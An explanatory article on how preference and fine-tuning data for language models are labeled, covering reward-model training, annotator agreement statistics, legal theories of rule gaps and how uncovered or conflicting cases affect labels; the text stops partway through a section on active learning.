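# How Edge Cases and Rare Scenarios Are Annotated in Preference and Fine-Tuning Data for Language Models

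## What are preference and fine-tuning data, and what is an edge case?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. That makes it good at continuing text, but not especially good at doing what a user asks. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behavior they want.

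The examples come in two main forms. A demonstration is an answer that a person writes for the model to imitate. A comparison is a judgment that one answer to a prompt (the text a user sends) is better than another. Preference data is a collection of comparisons. The people who write and compare answers are labelers, though many papers call them annotators. They follow a guideline, a set of written instructions for judging answers. An edge case is an item whose correct label the guideline does not settle.

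### One prompt, from the labeler to the model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic description of the process. It explains how OpenAI turned the model GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors. InstructGPT is old by the standards of the field, but its documentation is unusually full. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on the subject, Lambert calls the collection of this data one of the most opaque parts of the pipeline. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

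The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which labelers write answers to prompts and developers train the model to produce similar answers. For one of OpenAI's sample prompts, "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", a labeler writes five ideas without having to explain what makes a list of ideas good. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this step. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes it as copying behavior that people find desirable, without modeling the goal behind it.

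In the second step, the fine-tuned model produces four to nine answers to a prompt, and a labeler ranks them from best to worst. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine answers yield 36 comparisons. OpenAI collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts and dropped the ties.

From these comparisons the developers train a reward model, a separate model that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward. To connect rewards with human choices they need an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. In words: the probability that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B depends only on how far A's reward exceeds B's. In symbols:

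P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two rewards, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 raises it to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the probability, which depends only on the difference between rewards.

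Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss is −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is small when the reward model already scored the chosen answer higher and large when it did not. Suppose the model scores answer A 2 points above answer B. If the labeler picks A, the loss is 0.13 and the scores barely move. If the labeler picks B, the loss is 2.13 and training adjusts the scores about seven times as strongly. The formula has no term for the labeler's reason, so a choice of B has the same effect whether it came from carefully applying a clear rule, guessing at random on an item no rule covers, or misreading.

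In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts (about 31,000 in OpenAI's case), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model toward answers with higher scores. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from the version that supervised fine-tuning produced. Labelers aren't involved in this step. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Many developers now use a shortcut, direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

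Lambert points out that the chosen answer in a comparison only has to be better than the alternative shown, and both can be wrong.

Methods vary considerably between projects. For *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026), seven experts spent about a year building data for a model that follows Islamic ethical and legal traditions. They compared answers from three models and marked each one great, acceptable or unacceptable. They kept a prompt only if at least one answer was unacceptable, then wrote or edited a better one. The better answer could serve both as a demonstration and as the preferred answer in a comparison with the rejected one. This produced about 2,800 demonstrations and 5,400 comparisons.

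Their written framework allows for questions that have no single settled answer. Where scholars legitimately disagree, the experts wanted an answer that sets out the disagreement. A deeply contested question therefore need not be an edge case, because a labeler whose guideline has a rule for contested questions knows how to judge the answers.

### What the labeler sees

In 2022, OpenAI's labeling interface showed a user's instruction beside one of the model's answers, with buttons to submit or skip. The labeler gave the answer an overall rating from 1 to 7, then answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, gave harmful advice, or expressed a moral judgment. After rating every answer, the labeler ranked them on a second screen, where ties were encouraged if two seemed about equally good.

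*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons from the chipmaker NVIDIA, uses a more recent and more detailed form, and the paper includes the guideline in an appendix. The labeler first checks a list of flags, including ones for prompts that contain someone's personal data, ask for medical or legal advice, or ask for an answer longer than 2,000 words. Any flag ends the task. Otherwise, the labeler rates both answers from 1 to 5 on five scales (correctness, coherence, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness) and justifies each helpfulness score in writing. The labeler then marks one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other, or marks neither as valid, and explains the choice in a sentence or two. Labelers may use a search engine but not a chatbot.

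This form has no option for a tie, so labelers who consider two answers tied must mark the shorter one as slightly better. Lambert notes that the choice of scale determines whether labelers can record a tie, since a five-point scale has a midpoint and an eight-point scale does not. However, developers often reduce the finer grades to a win or loss before they train the reward model.

Some forms let labelers record doubt. For *FalseReject* (2025), a dataset meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests, labelers took about one second to judge whether a prompt contained anything that might make it look unsafe. They could answer Yes, No or Not Sure.

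Hard items can therefore drop out at several points before any model learns from them. The labeler may skip or flag the item, or call both answers invalid. Wang and colleagues discard every sample that received at least one "neither" vote. They also exclude comparisons from reward-model training if the averaged score rounds to zero.

### Gold labels and agreement

A project can check its labelers' work by comparing it with gold labels, which the project's own staff set. Ouyang and colleagues did this when hiring. They labeled a batch of prompts and answers themselves, gave the same batch to applicants, and used a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on rankings and on spotting sensitive text.

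The other method is to compare labelers with one another, using a statistic of inter-annotator agreement. The plain version is the percentage of items on which two people give the same label. Its weakness is that people who guess also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two labelers each judge the same 100 pairs of answers, with these results:

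| | Labeler 2 picks A | Labeler 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Labeler 1 picks A** | 50 | 10 |
| **Labeler 1 picks B** | 10 | 30 |

They agree on 80 pairs, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each picks A 60% of the time. If they chose independently at those rates, they would both pick A in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs and both pick B in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, which makes chance agreement 0.52. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement is no better than chance.

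The correction has the largest effect when one label is rare. Suppose the two labelers check 100 answers for harmful content. Both mark the same 2 as harmful, both clear the same 88, and each marks 5 more that the other clears. They agree 90% of the time, but kappa is only about 0.23 because nearly all of that agreement comes from answers that almost anyone would clear.

Reported agreement figures are hard to compare directly. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of very roughly 0.45 if each answer in a pair is equally likely to win. Wang and colleagues report 0.890, but this is a weighted kappa, which penalizes a near miss on the scale much less than an opposite verdict, and they computed it on filtered data. Three to five labelers judged each sample. The team kept the three judgments closest to each other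 and discarded the sample if those three lay more than two points apart. They cite this filtering as one reason for the high figure. The 0.890 therefore applies only to the samples they kept, and it provides little evidence about edge cases because a filter on disagreement probably removes many of them.

### Four kinds of case, and plain error

People who work with labeled data use "edge case" loosely. For *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 practitioners and researchers about labeling data for self-driving cars. They define edge cases as rare or ambiguous scenarios that are hard to label consistently. This definition combines how often an item appears with whether the guideline makes its label clear, though the two can vary independently.

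An invented guideline makes the difference easier to see. Suppose a company gives its labelers five rules for comparing a chatbot's answers:

- Prefer the answer with fewer factual errors.
- Prefer the answer that keeps to any length the user sets.
- Prefer an answer with a warning if the task could injure someone.
- Reject medical advice.
- Prefer the answer in the language of the prompt.

Some edge cases arise because the guideline has no rule about the difference between two answers. For example, a user asks the chatbot to talk to her as her late grandmother would have. One answer stays in character throughout. The other does the same but ends by suggesting that she call a friend.

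In one example of a conflict case, a user asks for a one-sentence explanation of how to use drain cleaner. One answer is a single sentence with no warning. The other takes three sentences because it warns against mixing the cleaner with bleach. The guideline has a length rule that favors the short answer and a safety rule that favors the long one, but it doesn't rank the two rules.

In a **borderline case**, a rule's wording is too vague to settle whether the rule applies. For example, a user asks how much coffee to drink before a morning run, and one answer names an amount while the other declines. It is unclear whether naming an amount counts as medical advice. Saeeda and colleagues report the same problem in their field, where labelers could not tell whether a construction worker on the road counts as a pedestrian.

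A prompt can be rare without being an edge case. Suppose a user writes in Esperanto, and one answer is in Esperanto and the other in English. Most labelers will never see such a prompt, but the language rule makes clear which answer is better.

Real guidelines contain many clear rules for odd inputs. For example, Wang and colleagues tell labelers that if a conversation opens with nonsense, they should judge how well the answer handles it, and that if a prompt mixes two languages, they should accept an answer in either.

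The reverse also happens. Someone asks the invented company's chatbot for a birthday message for a colleague, and one answer is jokey and the other heartfelt. Requests like this must be very common, but none of the five rules helps to choose between the two answers.

An item's category depends on both the item and the guideline. If the company adds a sixth rule, "prefer the more caring answer", the grandmother conversation changes from uncovered to borderline, because the rule applies but it is unclear whether staying in character or breaking it is more caring.

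Labeler error differs from all four because the guideline does settle the item and the labeler still gets it wrong. Wang and colleagues include an example where labelers could easily make this kind of error. A user asks who won the Euro 2024 soccer tournament. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and the city wrong, while the other names England and gets both details right. A labeler who counts mistakes will pick England. That choice is incorrect under the guideline, because labelers must weigh the overall impact of mistakes and the winner is the main thing the user asked for. Showing the labeler that passage fixes the error, but this can't be done for an edge case because the guideline has no passage that settles it.

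Edge cases and labeling errors look alike in the data because both appear as disagreement. Wang and colleagues drop samples on which the labelers are far apart. They say the task may have been too subjective, which suggests an edge case, or the labelers may have missed something important, which suggests an error. The filter discards both kinds of sample without distinguishing them.

The gaps in a set of rules can be counted exactly if the set is small enough. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, built an AI labeler, a language model that labels data in place of people. It describes each prompt and answer with ten attributes, such as the topic and whether the answer is a refusal. Eight written rules then turn those attributes into a verdict. The attributes allow 5,120 combinations. A computer check showed that no two rules with different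 verdicts apply to the same combination, so conflict cases cannot arise. But no rule applies to 476 of the combinations, about 9%.

Based on the published rules, 384 of those gaps involve topics that count as out of scope, such as gambling. The other 92 come from plain questions about a sensitive topic, such as "Why do people join violent gangs?", where the user doesn't want a method or steps and doesn't mention a study, historical or fictional purpose. Such questions are unlikely to be rare in real use.

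In the data that Lyu and Rahmani used, only 5 of 481 pairs contained an uncovered answer. That count is weak evidence of how often such answers occur naturally, because they had selected pairs that received a label in an earlier round.

Their system still had borderline cases, but these arose in applying the rules. The rules are precise, yet someone has to decide whether a given user "requests a specific method". Six human raters judged this for 200 prompts and split three to three on 17 of them.

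### How common are unclear items?

Ouyang and colleagues had their labelers tag prompts as well as judge answers. The labelers marked 7.9% of the prompts used to train the reward model as ambiguous, 6.9% as containing sensitive content and 1.1% as asking for a moral judgment. These percentages are approximate because the tags changed during the project and not every prompt received every tag.

Some of the sample prompts in the paper's appendix don't make clear what the user wants. One reads, in full, "start with where", and another is the line "I like to play Call of Duty" written four times. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to guess the user's intention as best they could, and to skip the input if the task was very unclear.

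The shares were much lower among the prompts for demonstrations, at 5.1% ambiguous, 0.9% sensitive and 0.3% moral. This is probably because labelers wrote almost nine tenths of those prompts themselves, whereas customers wrote most of the prompts for the reward model. People asked to invent tasks probably write few ambiguous or sensitive ones.

An ambiguous prompt is also not always an edge case, since the labeling guideline may have a good rule for ambiguity, and a clear prompt can be an edge case if no rule helps the labeler choose between two answers. The 7.9% is best read as the share of prompts that were likely to give labelers trouble.

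Directly comparable figures from newer training datasets are hard to find. The closest are for prompts from benchmarks, the standard test sets for models. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used the model GPT-4o to sort 3,580 of these prompts into categories, allowing more than one per prompt. It found 18.27% incomplete ("What is the best team in the league?"), 18.69% subjective and 76.17% open-ended, meaning that many different detailed answers would do. Only 1.87% were ambiguous, but that category covers only prompts with several possible meanings, such as "What is a transformer?". Prompts with missing information were counted as incomplete, whereas OpenAI's labelers may well have put both kinds under one heading. Three language models all classified 1,881 of the prompts, just over half, as needing more context.

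*Paved with True Intents* (2026), a study of safety classification, had labelers judge prompts chosen because they fell in a band of uncertainty. The study removed 222 of 1,946 judgments (11.4%), mostly because a labeler had flagged the item for removal. A random sample of prompts would presumably have led to fewer removals.

*Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers preferences across several media, not just text, started from a more ordinary pool of samples and discarded a far larger share of it. A small group of PhD students wrote the criteria for each comparison and then applied them. The project dropped 23% of samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the labelers could not agree on which output was better.

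## Why can no guideline settle every case, and whose judgement fills the gap?

A developer with too many edge cases might hope to eliminate them by writing better rules. Lawmakers, who also write general rules for cases they haven't seen, have a similar hope, and legal philosophers have argued for decades about how far it can succeed. Several recent papers on AI training borrow the philosophers' arguments.

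### The argument from legal theory

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave the standard example, a park that bans vehicles. The ban plainly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. In a passage reprinted in Harvard University's *Legal Theory*, Hart argues that a general word like "vehicle" must have a "core of settled meaning", where nobody doubts that it applies. The core has a penumbra around it, where the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. An item in the penumbra of a labeling rule is a borderline case.

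Hart called this property of language open texture. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* traces the term to the philosopher Waismann, who argued in 1945 that nobody can foresee all the conditions in which a word will be used.

Vague wording is only one reason guidelines leave cases unsettled. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares judges with AI models and draws on Hart's claim that people who regulate the future don't know all the facts that will come up and haven't fully decided what they want. Both are true of the invented company with five labeling rules. Probably nobody there imagined a user who wants to talk to her late grandmother, and if someone had raised it, the staff might well not have known which answer they preferred. When the rules don't settle a case, Hart says, a judge makes "a fresh choice between open alternatives".

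Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, disagreed with that last step, arguing that law contains principles as well as rules. A rule either applies or doesn't, whereas a principle has a weight, so a judge with two competing principles has to balance them. Dworkin thought a judge who has run out of rules is still bound, because the principles behind the law can favor one decision over another. Shiner discusses Dworkin's charge that Hart gives judges "strong discretion", meaning that no standard set by the authority binds their choice.

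The dispute affects how a project should interpret disagreement among labelers. If Hart is right, two careful labelers can choose different answers to a case the guideline doesn't cover without either making a mistake, whereas Dworkin's view implies that there is usually a better answer, which at least one of them missed. Both philosophers accept that somebody has to use judgment.

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, makes the argument for AI training using hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. A clearly stated principle can still leave open which facts of a case matter, how broadly to read the principle, and how much it weighs against others. Somebody settles these questions, though not necessarily the labeler. Razeghi notes that the deciding judgment can enter through the instructions, a tie-breaking rule or the way a project combines votes, and that nobody can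 recover it from the finished labels. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) observes that labelers normally don't record which guideline they relied on, so the link between rule and label is lost.

### Would a longer guideline close the gap?

No guideline can settle every case the way its writers would want if they saw the case. A company can make its guideline produce an answer every time by ranking its rules in case they conflict and adding a default for cases they don't cover, such as "if no other rule applies, prefer the shorter answer". NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 guideline already uses the shorter answer to break ties. But if two birthday messages differ in tone, a default about length produces a label that has nothing to do with which message is better.

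Defaults and rankings also don't settle borderline cases, because the labeler must still decide whether a rule's words fit. The company could add a page defining "medical advice", but the definition would consist of general words too. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart likewise writes that the rules courts use to interpret other rules can reduce uncertainty but not eliminate it, since they are general rules themselves. Reducing it is still useful, and *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports early success in making AI judgments more consistent by rewriting ambiguous rules.

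Examples have a similar problem. Caputo recounts Hart's story of a father who takes off his hat in church to show his son how to behave. The boy can't tell from the act alone which parts of it to copy. *Metis AI* (2026) draws the more radical conclusion from Wittgenstein that a community's ongoing practice, rather than the rule's text, fixes what a rule means in a new case. If that's right, labelers who have worked together for months could agree on cases their guideline leaves open, while a newcomer with the same document could not.

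The legal scholar Frederick Schauer thinks Hart's account claims too much. In *On the Open Texture of Law* (2011), he rejects the idea that law is necessarily more open than the language it is written in, and that legal rules must always be open to unforeseen exceptions. A company could take this as advice and tell labelers to apply each rule as worded, even when the result looks silly. That would remove doubts about exceptions, but not about what vague words mean.

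In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) tested how much a longer guideline helps when people label hate speech. They randomly split 60 crowdworkers into three groups of 20, gave each group different instructions, and had every group judge the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance like Cohen's kappa but works for more than two people.

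| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A request for their personal opinion | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| A question about "the criteria for hate speech", with a short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with a detailed guideline | 93.72% | 0.78 |

This was a hard test because Röttger and colleagues chose only posts on which earlier labelers had split two to one. The short definition didn't help, but the detailed guideline removed most of the disagreement. The case for writing better guidelines is therefore strong, at least for this task.

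Some disagreement remained, and the average doesn't show whether it came from random mistakes or a gap in the guideline. If each labeler had mislabeled about 3% of posts at random, agreement would be near 94%. It would also be near 94% if the labelers had been unanimous on 176 posts and split ten to ten on the other 24. In the second case, the guideline would have a gap covering about one post in eight.

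There are two other reasons for caution. High agreement means that labelers read the guideline the same way, but its writers might still disagree with the labels. Also, labeling hate speech means answering one yes-or-no question, whereas two chatbot answers can differ in accuracy, length, tone and safety at once, so a guideline for comparing them has many more rules that can conflict.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that adding a principle gives labelers guidance where they had none, but probably also creates new conflicts with existing principles. Making a principle more specific can reduce conflict, but leaves more cases uncovered.

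### How much do principles leave open in real data?

Buyl and colleagues also tried to measure the gap. They take a prompt with two answers and ask, for each principle in a list, whether it favors the first answer, the second or neither. Every pair then falls into exactly one of three classes:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favors an answer, and no principle favors the other one.
- **Conflict:** at least two principles favor different answers.
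- **Indifference:** no principle favors either answer.

In one illustration, a chatbot can say "Take an aspirin" or "See a doctor". A principle of being helpful favors the first response and a principle of referring people to experts favors the second, so the two principles conflict. This corresponds to a conflict case, while indifference corresponds to an uncovered case.

They then measure arbitrariness as the share of consensus pairs on which the labeler picked the answer that the principles oppose. A labeler choosing at random would score 50%.

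When two principles conflict, they measure how often each one wins, which they call its supremacy over the other. Suppose "avoid harm" and "be helpful" favor different answers in 200 pairs, and the labels match "avoid harm" in 140 of them. "Avoid harm" then has a supremacy of 70% over "be helpful", and the reverse is 30%. A principle that won every conflict with every other principle would be absolute.

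Buyl and colleagues turn these head-to-head results into one ranking by giving each principle a priority weight, much as chess ratings come from match results. They fit the weights with the Bradley-Terry formula, applying it to principles instead of answers.

Pairs of principles that conflict more often get more weight in the fit. Two rankings can then be compared by the share of principle pairs they put in opposite order. Identical rankings score 0%, reversed rankings 100%, and unrelated rankings about 50%.

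Buyl and colleagues used two public datasets of safety comparisons: the harmlessness part of Anthropic's hh-rlhf, with 2,354 test pairs, and PKU-SafeRLHF, with 16,422 evaluation entries. Neither came with a complete list of the principles behind it, so they borrowed 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project on training a chatbot with public input. These include being as helpful as possible, not saying racist or sexist things, and protecting free speech.

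The team had GPT-4o, rather than a person, judge which answer each principle favored, one principle at a time. The model could also reply that neither answer clearly did better or that the principle was irrelevant. Models sometimes favor whichever answer comes first, so the team asked about each pair in both orders and dropped the cases where the order mattered, which were 0.7% of cases for hh-rlhf and 3% for PKU-SafeRLHF.

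By this method, principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In the other 80–85%, they either agreed or favoured neither response. In both datasets, each principle favoured neither response more than half the time.

Labelers often went against a consensus:

| Whose choices | Arbitrariness, hh-rlhf | Arbitrariness, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, overall preference | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Human labels, helpfulness only | n/a | 20.0% |
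| Human labels, safety only | n/a | 14.0% |
| Reward models the team trained on the labels | 21.8–22.9% | 13.1–13.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.65% | 0.93% |

When principles conflicted in hh-rlhf, the human annotators gave none of them absolute priority. They most often favoured rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and protecting free speech ranked lowest, which is unsurprising in data collected to reduce harm.

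The trained reward models reproduced the human ranking fairly well, but ordered 14–21% of principle pairs the opposite way. The language models that the team then trained with those reward models ordered 44–71% of pairs the opposite way, and were no closer to the human ranking than they had been before.

### What the method cannot show

The labelers never saw the 21 principles. Anthropic largely let its crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" mean, so a labeler whose choice counts as arbitrary in the table may have followed her instructions. The people who labeled PKU-SafeRLHF used a different scheme of 19 harm categories, in which an answer that is safe in every category ranks above one that isn't. The 28.9% and 14.4% therefore measure how far the labels depart from GPT-4o's reading of principles the labelers weren't given. Labeling errors, a different sense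 of harm and mistakes by GPT-4o all contribute to these figures, and the method can't separate them.

GPT-4o's own near-zero score illustrates the problem. It supplied the verdicts that define consensus, so it was being checked against itself.

Some of those verdicts look odd. In one hh-rlhf example, a user says that some people will always be rich and others poor. One answer distinguishes inequality of wealth from inequality of opportunity, and GPT-4o picked it under five principles, including human equality and human rights. In the other, the assistant asks whether the user thinks social classes are natural. GPT-4o picked that one under "avoid professional advice", although neither answer gives professional advice. One doubtful verdict is enough to turn a five-principle consensus into a conflict, so the 15–20% could be too high, though it could also be too low if GPT-4o answered "neither"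 too readily.

The human labels are also pooled, as if one person had made all the choices. If "avoid harm" beats "be helpful" 70% of the time, every labeler might be weighing the two case by case, or 70% of labelers might always put avoiding harm first while the rest never do. The pooled figure would be the same, but only labelers who weigh each case would be using discretion in anything like the way a judge does.

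Buyl and colleagues acknowledge the problems with GPT-4o and the borrowed list, and call for datasets that document the reasons behind discretionary choices. Their results still support the modest conclusion that, even with a list of 21 broad principles, someone must weigh the principles against each other in a sizable minority of pairs. Razeghi makes the stronger claim that a large portion of such data falls under conflict or indifference. The reported 15–20% only loosely supports the claim about conflict, and the paper's text doesn't separate indifference from consensus.

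### Whose judgment should fill the gap?

Who gives the feedback has a measurable effect on the model. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) used 27,375 ratings from 1,095 participants to train models on feedback from different social groups. Models trained on feedback from liberal, white and female participants improved modestly over their comparison models, by 5.0, 4.7 and 3.4 percentage points respectively.

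*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) gives three possible accounts of what a labeler's judgment is supposed to contribute.

Under **extension**, labelers stand in for the developer's staff, who don't have time to judge everything. A good label is the one the staff would have given. If the staff disagree with a labeler, they can overrule her.

Under **evidence**, labelers know something that the staff don't. It may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find a word offensive. The staff would be irrational to ignore the labels, though better evidence could still outweigh them.

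Under **authority**, labelers have a right to decide. Coyne doesn't think a lone labeler has this right, but a group could acquire it if it were a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agreed to be bound by its decisions. The group would then act as a kind of "mini-legislature". One objection is that people can't have authority over a company that hires and manages them. Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies with power over the government itself.

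Each model implies a different way of running a labeling project:

| | Selecting labelers | Typical instruction | Checking the labels | Combining the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extension** | People who judge as the staff would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Gold labels and agreement | One winner is usually enough |
| **Evidence about facts** | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement | One winner is usually enough |
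| **Evidence about a community's views** | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Keep the percentages |
| **Authority** | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to say this? | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

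The last column directly affects the reward model. Suppose 60 of 100 labelers prefer answer A to answer B. If the project records only that A won, training keeps pushing A's reward further above B's, because the loss always shrinks as the gap grows. If the project keeps the 60:40 split, the loss is lowest when the reward model gives A a 60% chance of winning, which corresponds to a reward lead of about 0.41. Recording only the winner treats the 40 dissenters as noise, which is sensible if they were trying to guess the staff's opinion and guessed wrong, but a mistake if the project wanted to know how opinion divides.

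Coyne finds all three models in published work, judging by how researchers describe and justify their methods. OpenAI's InstructGPT is an example of extension, because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences" and hired people who agreed with them. Anthropic's early work is closer to evidence. Its researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, didn't filter them by agreement, and hoped for wisdom of the crowd. "Jury learning", a 2022 system, is an example of authority because it lets its operator choose which groups of labelers decide whether a comment is toxic, and in what proportions.

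Projects also mix the models, sometimes badly. Extension conflicts with authority, because a company that removes labelers for disagreeing with its staff destroys the independence that would give the group any authority. Evidence and authority can be combined, as in Coyne's example of a jury, whose verdict people accept both because it tends to be right and because its members were picked at random. A company that presents its labelers as independent while steering their choices can also appear to give up responsibility that it still holds.

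Guidelines can also fail by not saying whose view to apply. OpenAI's labelers had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which could mean by the company's standards, the public's or their own. Coyne suggests that this ambiguity may partly explain low agreement in the field. He doesn't test the idea, but the hate speech experiment is consistent with it. Labelers who got the short definition disagreed about as much as those asked for their personal opinion, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on, so those given the definition probably relied on their own views.

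That experiment was meant to illustrate Röttger and colleagues' distinction between prescriptive and descriptive annotation. Labelers in a prescriptive project apply one belief written into the guideline, while those in a descriptive project give their own beliefs. Neither approach is better in general, but if a project doesn't choose between them, its data will be useless, or at least hard to use, for either purpose.

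The distinction overlaps with Coyne's. Extension is prescriptive. Evidence about a community's views is normally descriptive, and authority is often descriptive too. Evidence about facts fits neither category very well, because a pharmacist who checks a dose is neither applying the developer's belief nor answering a survey.

Edge cases mostly disappear in a purely descriptive project, because any sincere answer to a question like "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" is correct. The difficulty is instead sampling enough people. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion takes dozens or hundreds of labelers per item, and they mention a study that used 641 people to label 15 examples. That is impractical for every item in a preference dataset with tens of thousands of comparisons.

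Coyne advises splitting the work and using the model that suits each kind of question. The developer can decide the chatbot's tone, because tone has no correct answer and the company owns the product. Experts should check medical doses, and a survey should settle what counts as offensive. For politically controversial topics, he recommends the authority model on grounds of democratic legitimacy. This advice is sensible but helps least with conflict cases. If an answer is better on tone but worse on safety, somebody has to weigh the two, and Coyne leaves open which model should govern that decision.

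### One uncovered case under the three models

None of the invented company's five rules covers the grandmother conversation. Suppose 100 labelers compare the two answers, and 60 prefer the one that stays in character over the one that ends by suggesting a call to a friend.

If the labelers are there to extend the staff's views, their vote is only a guess about what the staff would say. A careful labeler would look for hints in the existing rules. For example, the company wants warnings on dangerous tasks, which suggests it cares about users' welfare beyond what they ask for. If the staff then review the pair and prefer the response that mentions a friend, the 60 were wrong and the label is changed.

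If the company wants evidence about facts, it has to turn the case into a factual question, such as which answer leaves bereaved people better off a month later, and it should ask grief counselors instead of the 100 general labelers. If nine counselors each have a 60% chance of being right, independently of each other, the majority will be right about 73% of the time, though a good clinical study could be stronger evidence than all nine opinions.

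If the company wants evidence about what the public finds appropriate, the 60:40 split is itself the result, provided the 100 people are a fair sample. In that case, the reward model should learn to score staying in character slightly higher than breaking it.

To give the 100 people authority, the company would draw them at random and tell them that their decision would set the chatbot's behavior. Sixty votes would then win under majority rule, and the company would have to train on that answer even if all its staff preferred the other one.

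Coyne's criteria don't clearly favor one of these. Whether a chatbot should break character is partly a matter of style, which points to extension, and partly a matter of the user's welfare, which points to evidence. On an ordinary comparison form, annotators mark only which answer is better, so some of the 60 votes may be judgements of the performance and others may reflect thoughts about the user's grief.

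## How are rare cases found, and how does rarity affect labelers?

Someone has to find a case the guideline doesn't cover before anyone can judge how to label it. Conversations like the one with the late grandmother might turn up once in many thousands, so a project that reads prompts at random will miss most of them.

### The arithmetic of random sampling

If a type of case makes up a small share p of all prompts, a project needs about 3/p random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. This is because the chance that n random prompts contain none is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. For a case that occurs once in 10,000 prompts, the project would need about 30,000 prompts, nearly as many as OpenAI used to train InstructGPT's reward model. Those prompts would contain three examples on average.

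*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a classifier for harmful text. In a sample of real user prompts, 0.04% included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful threats. By the 3/p rule, it would take 7,500 random prompts to be fairly sure of seeing one that included self-harm, and about 18,000 to be fairly sure of seeing a hateful threat.

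The obvious remedy is an automatic filter that picks out likely cases for labelers to read. Suppose a filter catches 95% of a rare kind of prompt and wrongly flags only 1% of everything else. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, this is what it does to a million prompts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Rare cases** | 95 | 5 |
| **Other prompts** | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Labelers who read all 10,094 flagged prompts find 95 real cases, so about 99% of what they read is a false alarm. The filter still helps, since reading the same number of randomly chosen prompts would turn up about one case. But for even half of the flagged prompts to be real cases, the filter would have to wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,000 ordinary prompts, instead of 1 in 100.

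The five cases the filter missed are harder to deal with. Cases like them occur about once in 200,000 unflagged prompts, so a project would have to read roughly 600,000 to be fairly sure of seeing one. They are probably unrepresentative too, because a filter tends to miss the cases least like its training examples.

Filtering also distorts any estimate of how common the cases are, unless the project records each item's chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system at Pinterest that samples what users viewed each day. The system uses a model's scores to sample risky content more often and a language model to label the sample, but the estimate stays unbiased. The standard correction weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. If a project picks one in 10 risky items and one in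 1,000 others, each violation it finds counts as 10 in the risky group and as 1,000 in the rest.

### Active learning

Active learning improves the filter as labeling goes on. The project trains a model on the labels collected so far, uses it to select the next items for people to label, and repeats both steps with the larger set.

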